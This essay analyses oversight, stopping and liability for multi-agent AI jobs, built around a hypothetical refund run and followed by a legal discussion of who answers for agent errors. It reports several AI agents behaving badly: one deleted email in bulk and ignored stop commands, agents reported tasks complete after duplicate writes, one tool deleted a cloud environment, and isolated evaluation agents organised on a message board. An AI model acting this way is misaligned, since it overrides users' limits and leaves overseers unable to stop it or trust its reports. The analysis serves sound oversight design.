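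Anthropic's built-in tools, including the command line, default to "always allow", while tools from MCP servers default to "always ask". If the sub-agents in the refund job use a command-line program to issue refunds, all 200 go out without a request for approval. If the billing tools are on an MCP server, each sub-agent stops at its first lookup to ask for approval while the manager is on her way home. A session normally waits indefinitely for an answer, but a call from a workflow run's agent waits only until the run finishes with that agent or ends. The manager could therefore find in the morning that the run is over and no refunds have gone out.

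At five tool calls per row, the job makes 1,000 calls. If she stayed to approve each one, at ten seconds per call, she would need nearly three hours for a run that should take 50 minutes. The company could let the lookups run without approval, but the remaining 600 writes would still take her 100 minutes. The sub-agents would spend much of that time waiting for her.

The manager's answers would not reliably have protected Ms Lind's balance, because a request to set it to $70 does not show the $80 that sub-agent 1 wrote 16 minutes earlier. Waiting for approval can also cause a lost update. Suppose sub-agent 1 reads $100 and waits 20 minutes for permission to write $80. Meanwhile, sub-agent 3 reads the same $100 and asks to write $70. If the manager allows both, one correction is lost. The request should show the manager the current balance next to the proposed one, and the tool should check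 the balance again when it writes.

Recorded approvals also don't prove that a person decided anything. One of Anthropic's code examples approves every pending call in a loop to demonstrate the interface. A company that copied it into the refund job would have 200 approvals on file for refunds that nobody had looked at.

The "auto" policy spares the manager most of the questions. The server bases its decision on the tool, the input, the agent's earlier calls and what the user has asked for. It does not treat messages between threads as the user's intent, so an orchestrator can't widen the manager's instruction by rewording it for a sub-agent. The company must still be careful about what it sends in the manager's name. Anthropic warns that text from outsiders counts as the user's intent if an application relays it in a user message, so a pasted complaint demanding $500 could help get a $500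 refund approved. The company also can't override a denial, so someone might have to issue a large but legitimate refund by hand. Anthropic doesn't describe the policy as adding up amounts across sub-agents, so the company should not rely on it to enforce a limit on the total.

### A limit on total refunds

A limit belongs in the refund tool, because all four sub-agents have to use it. Let L be the limit, P the total that the payment service has confirmed, and Q the total of refunds that the tool has sent without learning the outcome. The tool may send a new refund of x dollars only if

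P + Q + x ≤ L.

The tool has to check the total and reserve x in one database transaction. Suppose P + Q is $4,980 and the limit is $5,000. If four sub-agents each read $4,980 before any reserves $20, all four pass the check and the total reaches $5,060. This is the same fault as the lost update in Ms Lind's balance, except that here it affects the limit.

After a timeout, the amount stays in Q until someone finds out whether the refund went through. Until then, a refund that never took effect still counts against the limit, which is safer than overspending. A retry with the same idempotency key uses the existing reservation. The company could avoid the shared total by giving each sub-agent its own limit of $1,250, but then a batch with many annual subscriptions would stop early while other batches had money left.

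A limit on total refunds does not control who receives the money. If the finance department raises the limit to $10,500, the tool could still send $5,000 to one customer. So the tool should also allow only one refund per charge, for no more than the amount charged. When a refund exceeds a limit, the tool should refer it to a person and tell the sub-agent to move on, because an ordinary error message might prompt the sub-agent to try a smaller amount or another tool.

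At four refunds a minute and an average of $52.50 each, the company pays out $210 a minute. If the manager needs ten minutes to notice a fault and stop the run, the company pays out another $2,100. The tool could instead release the first ten refunds, worth about $525, and hold the other 190 until she has checked them.

In Claude Managed Agents, the company can build this check as a custom tool, which its own application runs, so every refund has to pass through the company's code. In the Agents API, sub-agents cannot use function tools, so the company would put the check behind an MCP server.

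The session budget is no substitute, because it caps what the company pays for the models. A sub-agent uses about as many tokens to refund $300 as to refund $25. Anthropic also doesn't allow developers to add a budget after they create the session.

### What reaches a person who is watching

The manager could watch the run through Anthropic's event stream, which shows the workflow run's name, description and phases, then when each phase starts and ends. She would see that the refund phase had begun, but not how many refunds had gone out or for how much. According to Anthropic, the console's session list shows status, token usage and cost, which again means the cost of the models.

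Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes a more condensed display, a Claude Code screen that lists all of a user's background sessions so that the user can "step in only when one needs you". Each row has the session's name, its latest status or question, and a time, and Anthropic shows the rows grouped under "Needs input", "Working" and "Completed". This is a sensible way to follow 20 jobs as long as the agents detect when they need help, but neither of the sub-agents that handled Ms Lind's account produced a question.

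By the time her case reaches a screen like this, nothing is left of it:

| Level | What remains of Ms Lind's case |
|---|---|
| Sub-agent 3's tool calls | Read $100 at 18:00, wrote $70 at 18:46 |
| Sub-agent 3's report | "50 refunds issued, 50 balances corrected, 50 emails sent" |
| Orchestrator's answer | "All 200 customers refunded" |
| Status row | "Completed" |

A summary can also mislead when every word of it is true. The developer in *I told a sub-agent to check before committing. Minutes later, I didn't* had authorised a change to a shared database on condition that its tests passed. The agent reported 911 tests passed, 29 skipped and none failed. The skipped tests needed a live database, and one of them was the only test of the barrier between different customers' data that the change was meant to add. When that test ran, it failed. The developer caught the problem only because the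 agent had added that it had not yet checked the live database. An orchestrator that shortened the report to "tests pass" would have removed the warning. This is one person's account, but any approval that depends on a summary has the same weakness if the summary omits what the agent did not check. By contrast, the agents in Li's tests usually reported a task as complete even after duplicating a write.

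OpenAI's service gives a watcher similar material. An application can follow a session by stream or receive a notification when the agent finishes or needs input. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* describes a dashboard where users can look up a session and inspect its turns, tool calls and sub-agents. According to OpenAI, the content agents exchange may be plain text or encrypted, so a watcher may not always be able to read what the main agent told a sub-agent. Developers also have to decide which failures should raise an alarm. A code example from OpenAI passes every event to the developer's own function and stops with an error if the session fails, but a failed or cancelled turn stops it only if the turn belongs to the main agent. If a developer used this code unchanged and sub-agent 2's turn failed, the program would keep waiting for the main agent.

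Figures from the payment service and the billing database would be more useful to the manager. For each account, the refunds should equal the reduction in the balance. Ms Lind's refunds would total $50, but her balance reduction would be $30. A gap is normal for the few seconds between a refund and its balance correction, but a program could alert the manager to any gap that lasts longer than two minutes. She could then learn of the error before the run ended, without reading a transcript.

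She should be careful about fixing it herself while the sub-agents are still working, because she would become a fifth writer. The same night, the developer with the skipped tests saved two files to a shared code repository without checking for other agents' pending changes, minutes after warning a sub-agent to do that check. The save also included 32 files that two other agents were deleting. Nothing was lost, but only because replacements for the deleted material already existed.

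### Interrupting a run

To stop the agent in Claude Managed Agents, the manager's software sends an interrupt. The service confirms that it has queued the interrupt, but the agent may still be running at that point. A model response in progress ends at once, but Anthropic notes that the interrupt can take longer to apply while tool calls are running. The event that marks the end of the turn contains the same reason as for a turn that finished normally, so a status screen that relies on this field would show an interrupted job as completed.

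An interrupt can target a single thread. If it names no thread, it reaches every unarchived thread, according to Anthropic's *Events*, a reference that predates workflow runs. Anthropic states that an interrupt does not end a workflow run. It can pause one, but the service may not send an event when a run pauses, so the manager can't take the lack of an event as evidence that the refunds have stopped.

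A run also pauses when the session reaches its budget. It resumes automatically when someone raises or removes the budget, unless an interrupt has also paused it. For example, if the refund run reaches its budget overnight and a developer raises the budget in the morning so that the main agent can write its summary, the refunds also start again.

In the Agents API, the equivalent is to cancel the active turn, which according to OpenAI stops current work and keeps the conversation. Sub-agents' turns have their own events, so the company's software should confirm that each sub-agent has stopped, not just that the main agent's turn was cancelled. Deleting the session is a separate command. Someone in a hurry might use it first, but an investigator will need the session's history to work out which refunds went through.

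### The agent that kept deleting email

Stop commands have failed even with one agent. Huang recounts the case of Yue, a researcher at Meta who gave OpenClaw, an AI agent, access to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent's memory system dropped that condition, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue sent several stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued until she terminated its process by hand.

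Huang cites the case as an example of oversight that had no effect, but doesn't explain why the agent ignored the messages. Terminating the process worked because it didn't depend on the model, whereas both of Yue's safeguards were text that the model had to remember and act on.

The refund manager would be in a weaker position. The agents run on the provider's computers, so she has no local process to terminate. If the refunds are in a workflow run, the main agent can't send messages to the agents doing the work, so a "stop" typed into the conversation would not reach them.

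### What a complete stop requires

Stopping an agent doesn't recall a request it has already sent. *Cancelling a Run*, from the documentation for Agno, a framework for building agents, explains that a cancelled run stops at its next checkpoint, so an operation in progress may finish, and that cancelling does not reverse effects outside the system. According to Vectara's *Multi-client steering*, when a user interrupts an agent, the platform ends each running tool call with an artificial error, so the agent treats the call as failed. If the call was a refund, the payment service may have carried it out anyway. An agent that later resumes could then send the money again because its history lists the refund as failed.

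Suppose the manager orders a stop half a minute after 18:20. The sub-agents have finished 80 rows, are partway through four, and have not started 116. A complete stop then has five parts:

1. Close the company's refund, balance and email tools to this run. New calls then fail, whichever agent makes them.
2. Halt the orchestrator and any workflow run, so that neither starts replacement sub-agents. Deny calls that are waiting for permission, because Anthropic warns that an interrupt may leave them waiting.
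3. Revoke the run's credentials, including any tokens that sub-agents obtained by exchange. If other programs use the same login, they stop too, which is a good reason to give each run its own.
4. Wait until no earlier request can still take effect, then look up every outstanding refund by its key.
5. Sort the 200 rows into complete, not started and partly done, and finish or compensate for the partly done ones.

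An immediate stop may leave four customers with a refund but no balance correction. The company could instead let each sub-agent finish its current row, which takes less than a minute. That is better if the manager only wants to pause the job, but if the refunds are wrong, it may send four more. The fourth step is the hardest to complete because, without a limit on how long a request can take, nobody can be certain that the last refund has arrived.

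### The next morning

If nobody stopped the run, the manager reads that all 200 customers have their refunds. She can accept or reject that summary, but by then her choice doesn't affect the money or the emails. She can still correct Ms Lind's balance to $50.

What the manager learns depends on what someone asked the agents to report. Anthropic suggests instructing a run to list any items it did not cover because an agent failed. That list would include a customer whom a sub-agent never reached, but not Ms Lind, because both her rows count as covered. To spot her case, the manager needs the comparison between refunds and balances, with the exceptions listed above the summary.

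### Reserving review for large or irreversible effects

The argument against constant approval is that it defeats the purpose of a background run, since the manager delegated the job so that she could go home. Answering 600 questions would take her 100 minutes, when the sub-agents could have finished the job in 50 minutes without her, and she may stop reading the questions long before the last one.

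The usual reply is that people should review only large or irreversible actions. One of OpenAI's example applications investigates alerts by itself and asks for approval before it takes recovery actions. In the refund job, however, reviewing every irreversible write would still mean reviewing 400 of the 600, because refunds and emails make up that many. A $100 threshold would leave 20 approval requests, one for each annual subscription, but small errors could add up. If the sub-agents paid all 180 monthly refunds twice, the company would lose $4,500 without anyone being asked for approval.

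The threshold therefore has to work with the total limit and the approved list. Before the run, the manager would approve the list of refunds and the text of the email. During the run, she would hear only about refunds that are not on the list, refunds that would exceed a limit, and refunds with an unknown outcome. If 5% of the 200 requests time out, she would have ten unresolved refunds, few enough to examine properly, and most could wait until morning.

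This depends on someone deciding beforehand which effects matter and, as with Atomix, labelling the tools correctly. Huang's more basic objection is that harm can build up from permitted steps before anyone has identified a risk to watch for. Refunds are relatively easy to protect against this because the company can count dollars, but an instruction such as "tidy up our customer records" has no comparable quantity to limit. For that kind of job, the sub-agents could work on a copy of the records, and a person could compare it with the original before any change goes live.

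## Who answers for the result

Ms Lind's account shows $70 in charges instead of $50. Suppose the company collects the $70 before anyone compares the refunds with the balances, so she pays $20 too much. She asks who is responsible, and the answer depends on which of several things she means by "responsible".

### Four kinds of responsibility

A party causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without something it did or failed to do. It is to blame if it also fell short of what others could reasonably expect of it. It owes an explanation if others are entitled to ask what happened and why, and it owes compensation if it must make up for the loss. One does not imply another. For example, a shop that sells a faulty kettle owes the buyer a refund even if nobody there could have known about the fault.

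Writers on AI often argue past each other because they mean different things by responsibility. According to *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, a philosophy paper, some ask whether a machine can deserve punishment, while others ask about answerability, the obligation to explain and justify conduct.

Five parties were involved in the refund job. Suppose an outside firm owns the billing service, and one company provides the orchestrator while another develops the model. Anthropic and OpenAI each do both in their own hosted services.

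| Party | Part in causing the wrong balance | Blame | Explanation owed | Compensation owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Gave the instruction | Little, since she did not know that two rows shared an account | What she asked for and what she checked | None to Ms Lind, because her employer pays |
| Her employer | Chose the tools and put four writers on one database | The most, since it could have sorted the list or checked each write | To Ms Lind, what went wrong | $20 to Ms Lind |
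| Orchestrator's provider | Ran the split and the sub-agents | Depends on what it promised and warned about | To the employer, the records of the run | To the employer, if it broke their contract |
| Model developer | Trained the model that split the list by row | Little, since 50 rows each is a sensible split | What the model does unreliably | Probably none |
| Owner of the billing service | Accepted a balance worked out from an old figure | Some, if it offered no safe way to subtract an amount | To the employer, the log of writes | To the employer, if it broke their contract |

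The table omits the sub-agents because they can cause a result but can't answer for it. Sub-agent 3 has no money to compensate anyone, and any explanation it writes afterward is weak evidence of why it acted.

### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the outcome. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in the 1990s because large teams build software partly from components that other teams wrote.

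This problem can arise because people don't know who did what, or because they know but nobody did anything bad enough to deserve blame. Good records help only in the first case. In the refund job, the company could have a perfect log and still find that every contribution looks reasonable. The manager's instruction was clear, the batches were equal, the sub-agents calculated correctly, and the billing service carried out the requests it received.

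However, "reasonable by itself" is too low a standard for someone whose job is to make the parts work together. The company's developer gave four agents write access to the same balances, so the job included asking what would happen if two of them wrote to the same balance. Having more contributors also doesn't automatically reduce anyone's share, because under Chockler and Halpern's measure several parties can each have the full degree of responsibility.

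### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* summarises his argument as saying that people can legitimately be blamed for an event only if they had some ability to predict and control it, and that machine learning can make both very difficult. The argument must also assume that the machine itself cannot be responsible. If both claims hold, nobody is responsible for the harm, however severe it is.

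A developer who lets several programs write to one database can predict that two of them will sooner or later overwrite each other, because engineers have known about lost updates for decades. Nobody could have predicted that sub-agent 3 would overwrite Ms Lind's balance at 18:46:20, but blame doesn't require foreseeing the exact event. Careless drivers are to blame for their accidents even though most didn't foresee exactly what would happen. The company also had enough control to be blamed. It couldn't steer each step, but it could have sorted the list by account or supplied a tool that subtracts.

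*Find the Gap* objects more broadly that people routinely act with incomplete knowledge and control, and others still hold them responsible. If four human clerks had made the same corrections from the same list, people would still hold someone responsible for the wrong balance.

The attack that METR investigated is a better candidate for a gap. The agents in OpenAI's evaluation were supposed to be isolated, and it is plausible that no employee foresaw that hundreds of them would organise on a message board. But OpenAI chose to run the agents, and it was OpenAI's job to isolate them. That supports asking the company for an explanation, whether or not any one person deserves blame.

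### Blame that falls on the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, described a different mistake, the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator closest to an accident absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, applies the term to people whom an organisation places in a chain of AI agents merely to take on liability, without meaningful control over the outcome.

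The manager is the obvious candidate. If she had approved the request to write $70, her name would be next to the wrong balance, but blaming her would be unfair because the request would not have shown her the conflict. Blaming her would be fairer if the company had shown her a list with 200 charges and 199 accounts and she had approved it without reading it. Whether a person in the loop is a safeguard or a crumple zone depends largely on whether she had enough information to spot the error.

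Pressure from an employer also affects who is to blame. According to Huang, Amazon set its engineers a target of doing at least 80% of each week's work with its AI programming tool. Some weeks later, AWS had a 13-hour outage because the tool chose to delete and rebuild a cloud environment. An engineer who uses a tool to meet such a target has less choice about the risk than the executive who set it, so blame should not stop at the engineer.

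### The view that there is no gap

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the idea of a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* sets out the argument as a dilemma. If people can trace responsibility for the harm to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If they can't, and machines are not fit to receive blame, then it would not be right to blame anyone, so it is a mistake to demand a culprit and there is still no gap.

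In the refund job, responsibility is easy to trace to people. The company chose to use the system, and its developer chose the tools. The choice to use the system settles who should explain the error and who should repay Ms Lind. Some people would say it settles the whole matter, which is a simpler claim than Tigard's dilemma. But it doesn't settle blame, because a company can deploy a system with great care and still have an accident.

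The dilemma is less satisfying when no human is at fault. It may then be right to stop looking for a culprit, but Ms Lind is still $20 short, so a rule about who pays her needs a basis other than blame.

*Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard that people can make sense of responsibility despite gaps in knowledge and control, but objects that he doesn't clearly explain what justifies holding people responsible. It suggests that the practice is worthwhile because it makes people more responsible agents. This fits the refund job well. A developer who has to explain the wrong balance will probably replace the tool that sets balances with one that subtracts from them. Rebuking sub-agent 3 would achieve nothing, because the next run starts with a fresh context.

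In a later paper, *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard considers how people locate responsibility by demanding answers. The useful person for Ms Lind to ask is someone who can read the records and change the system. That excludes the sub-agents and probably the manager, who may not have access to the session viewer.

### Whose act a refund is

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, called the principal, and can bind the principal within its authority. A human agent also owes duties to the principal, who can sue if the agent breaks them. An AI sub-agent owes no legal duties and has no assets, so agency law applies to it only by analogy.

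Huang cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who describes AI agents as a new kind of agency problem. Huang argues that the further a human decision is from an agent's final output, the harder it becomes to say that a person meaningfully authorised the result. Economists usually explain agency problems by the delegate's motives. Tomašev and colleagues, for example, write that a delegate may withhold information or follow its own interests. The lost update can be explained without such motives, because both sub-agents did as the manager asked.

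The law is more direct about who is responsible to outsiders. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows automated programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed the transaction. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) reports that 49 US states have adopted the Act. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on wrong information from the airline's chatbot, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. By the same reasoning, the refunds and balance corrections are the company's acts, whichever sub-agent carried them out.

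Srinivasan, a graduate law student writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog in 2026, thinks this reasoning fails when an orchestrator selects agents from other companies during the run. An employer normally answers for its employees because it authorised their work, but here no person chose the combination of agents. This is a serious difficulty for claims against the firms that built those agents, but it matters less for a claim against the company that started the run and sells the service under its own name.

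### Contract and negligence

Ms Lind's simplest claim is under her contract. She owed $50 for the month and the company collected $70, so it owes her $20. She can prove this with her subscription terms and her bank statement. She doesn't have to show that anyone was careless, or even know that the company uses AI.

A negligence claim requires more than a contract claim. According to the California Legislature's analysis of its bill AB 316, the state's general rule makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. Sorting a list by account before splitting it takes almost no effort, so a company that skipped this step would struggle to show ordinary care. But courts in many places limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, which is another reason for Ms Lind to rely on her contract.

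California's Civil Code section 1714.46 (AB 316), in force since 1 January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. In a Californian court, the company could not argue that sub-agent 3 acted on its own, but it could argue that the billing service should have rejected an outdated balance.

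The statute covers every defendant who developed, modified or used the AI, so when the systems of three companies interact, none of them can use the defence. Srinivasan objects that the statute does not settle which company loses the defence in that case, but the unsettled question is how to divide the loss among the three.

### The European rules on defective products

Product liability is stricter because the injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends it to software. Under a correction published in May 2026, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Both hosted services opened before that date, so a court might first have to decide which rules apply. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*,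 a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules.

The introductory notes to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) classify software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and treat AI providers as manufacturers. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a firm that develops a product for its own use, so a company that builds its own refund system could also be one.

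Nevertheless, the directive would not help Ms Lind. It covers death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes. Her balance is professional data because it is a record in the company's billing system, and the introductory notes exclude purely financial losses such as her $20. The company can't use the directive to recover duplicate refunds either, because only natural persons have a right to compensation.

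A job that destroyed a customer's private data would be covered. Suppose a photo-storage company asks its orchestrator to remove duplicate albums, and two sub-agents each handle one of a customer's two copies of her family photos. Each checks that the other copy exists and then deletes its own, so both copies disappear. If no free backup exists, the customer can claim for her material losses, although putting a price on family photos may be difficult.

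Several rules would make her claim easier:

- Once she has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
- If proof is excessively difficult because of technical complexity, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it.
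- If several firms are liable for the same damage, she can claim the full amount from any of them.

The company may rebut the presumptions, but it can't use a contract term to limit what it owes her. It could also argue in its defence that scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. That would probably fail, because database textbooks describe this kind of conflict.

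These rights depend on national laws, which were far from complete as the deadline approached. Jones Day reported in June 2026 that only Hungary had adopted its law. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that no Irish draft had appeared by 4 December, five days before the deadline. Britain is further behind. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission opened a consultation on a similar change in October 2026 and expects to finish its report in late 2027.

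### Whether a missing record defeats the claim

Srinivasan's central argument is that without a record of the instructions and data passed between agents at each handoff, an injured person will find it nearly impossible to show which agent caused the harm, and a court will have no basis for dividing the fault. The post relies on legal reasoning and comparisons with fields such as automated trading, and doesn't cite a case in which a claim failed for this reason.

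How much the missing record matters depends on who is suing whom:

| Claim | What the claimant has to show | Effect of a missing handoff record |
|---|---|---|
| Ms Lind against the company, in contract | What she owed and what she paid | Almost none |
| The photo customer against the storage company, under the directive | An obvious malfunction, or a likely defect if proof is too difficult | Small |
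| An injured person against three developers, in negligence | Which developers were careless, and that this caused the harm | Possibly fatal |
| The refund company against its provider, in contract | That the provider broke a promise and thereby caused the loss | Possibly fatal |

The photo customer's case shows a weakness in the duty to disclose. The duty covers evidence at the company's disposal, which may not include a log that nobody kept, so the presumption that follows a refusal to disclose might not apply. The customer could still rely on the obvious malfunction, and the company would have no log to rebut her with. The directive therefore gives firms a reason to keep records, although it doesn't require them to.

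American courts can shift the burden of proof too. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired toward a third man, who could not prove whose shot had hit his eye. The Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. But if a lost update arises between well-made agents from three companies, there may be no careless party to whom a court could shift the burden.

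Srinivasan's argument is therefore most convincing for harm that crosses several companies and causes only financial loss. According to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026), the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in the ordinary rules but formally withdrew it in late 2025. Outside product liability, claims for such harm mostly depend on national law.

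Srinivasan suggests that regulators require a log at every handoff, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced, and who built it. Such a log would only partly explain Ms Lind's balance. It would show that the orchestrator put her two rows in different batches, but it would not show sub-agent 3's use of an outdated balance, because the sub-agents interacted only through the database and never handed anything to each other.

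### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties in advance instead of compensating people afterwards. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

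None of this is likely to apply to the refund job, because correcting subscription bills is not among the high-risk uses that the Act lists. It would be more likely to apply if a company used the same orchestrator to assess people's creditworthiness. However, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The articles also leave much of the detail open. Article 12 requires a log of events but doesn't mention sub-agents or the version of a record that each one read. A company could comply and still be unable to tell two sub-agents apart. Compliance may also affect compensation, because under the product directive a court presumes a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The courts would have to decide whether a logging duty is such a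 requirement.

### A named owner for each run

Several proposals would settle, before a run starts, who answers for the result. The simplest attaches a person's name to the run. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the human accountable for it, from delegation, which gives the agent temporary permission to act through a signed credential. In the paper's example, Alice owns an agent and allows it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission expires automatically.

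For the refund job, the credential could name the manager, allow refunds of up to $5,000 for the whole run, and expire at 20:00. The expiry would stop a forgotten sub-agent from resuming the next day. The scheme provides a way to record an owner that others can check, but it is not evidence that runs with named owners go better.

According to a figure Huang cites, only 28% of organisations deploying autonomous AI can reliably connect an agent's actions to a human sponsor.

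Naming a person as accountable can also make them a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The manager knows which customers the company owes, but she can't change the balance tool and may not know how to stop the run. It would be fairer to make her responsible for the list, the amounts and the wording of the email, and to name a developer who is responsible for the tools and has the power to shut them off. Both would have to explain their part if something went wrong, but the company would still have to pay the compensation.

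### Limits on passing work on

Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for longer chains of delegation. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B answers to A for everything C does, though B can seek compensation from C under their own agreement. An agent that delegates must also pass on less authority than it holds, limited to what the subtask needs. The inline agents in Claude Managed Agents don't follow this rule by default, since they receive the same tools as the main agent.

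The paper also proposes "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask a human for new authority. An orchestrator can't pay anyone, so in practice accepting liability would mean its provider insures the user. Stopping to ask is easier to arrange. A firebreak at $5,000 would have sent the refund job back to the manager at about the 96th refund.

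These rules suit a market in which separate companies own the agents and sign contracts. In the refund job, all the agents work for one company, so a promise by sub-agent 3 to compensate the orchestrator would mean nothing. The proposal also has each agent verify the work of the agents below it and sign a statement that the work is complete. That would not have revealed the error, because sub-agent 3 read back the $70 it had written, and the orchestrator could have followed the procedure and still certified a wrong balance.

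The framework draws on research into human organisations, including studies of how many workers one manager can supervise. Its authors present it as a proposal and acknowledge that the checks would add delay and cost. They also warn that poorer users could become unable to afford reliable delegation.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) divides liability by role instead of by position in the chain. The agent's provider would answer for actions outside the permitted scope and for missing logs. The platform on which the agent acts would answer for careless security, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding warnings. Ms Lind's case fits none of these, because the sub-agents stayed within their scope, the billing service was secure and the manager was honest. The paper's general principle, that responsibility belongs to whoever is best able to prevent, monitor or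 control the risk, is more useful here. For the lost update, that is most likely the company. *Delegation Rights* acknowledges that its economic model does not lead to a single liability rule.

One option Srinivasan suggests is to presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent is mainly responsible. That would give an injured person an obvious firm to sue. In the refund job, the presumption would fall on the provider even though the company could have prevented the error more cheaply, so the provider would need a realistic chance to rebut it.

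### Singapore's framework

Singapore has published the most detailed official guidance. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a government announcement from January, describes the framework as guidance for organisations, so the framework creates no right to compensation. The current version, the Infocomm Media Development Authority's (IMDA) *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May. It starts from the principle that humans remain responsible when agents act autonomously. Because several parties may build and run an agent, it advises organisations to define who is responsible for what, both among their own staff and with outside suppliers.

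The framework asks organisations to consider how severe an error would be and whether they could reverse it. Dayos, a company that automates office work, used similar criteria to sort its internal IT requests. Agents handle about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. Agents do not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Refunds would probably belong with the requests that need approval, since the company can recover only part of the money.

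IMDA also lists risks specific to groups of agents, such as miscoordination, and gives the example of agents that interpret a user's intent differently. The sub-agents that changed Ms Lind's balance understood the manager's intent the same way, so a company that tested only for such disagreements would miss the lost update.

The evidence for the framework comes from practical experience. More than 60 companies commented on the first version, and several contributed case studies. Dayos reports that it replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gives no error rates and no comparison with the time before it assigned these responsibilities. The figures show that a company can afford to divide work this way, but not that its customers suffer fewer mistakes or get refunds sooner.
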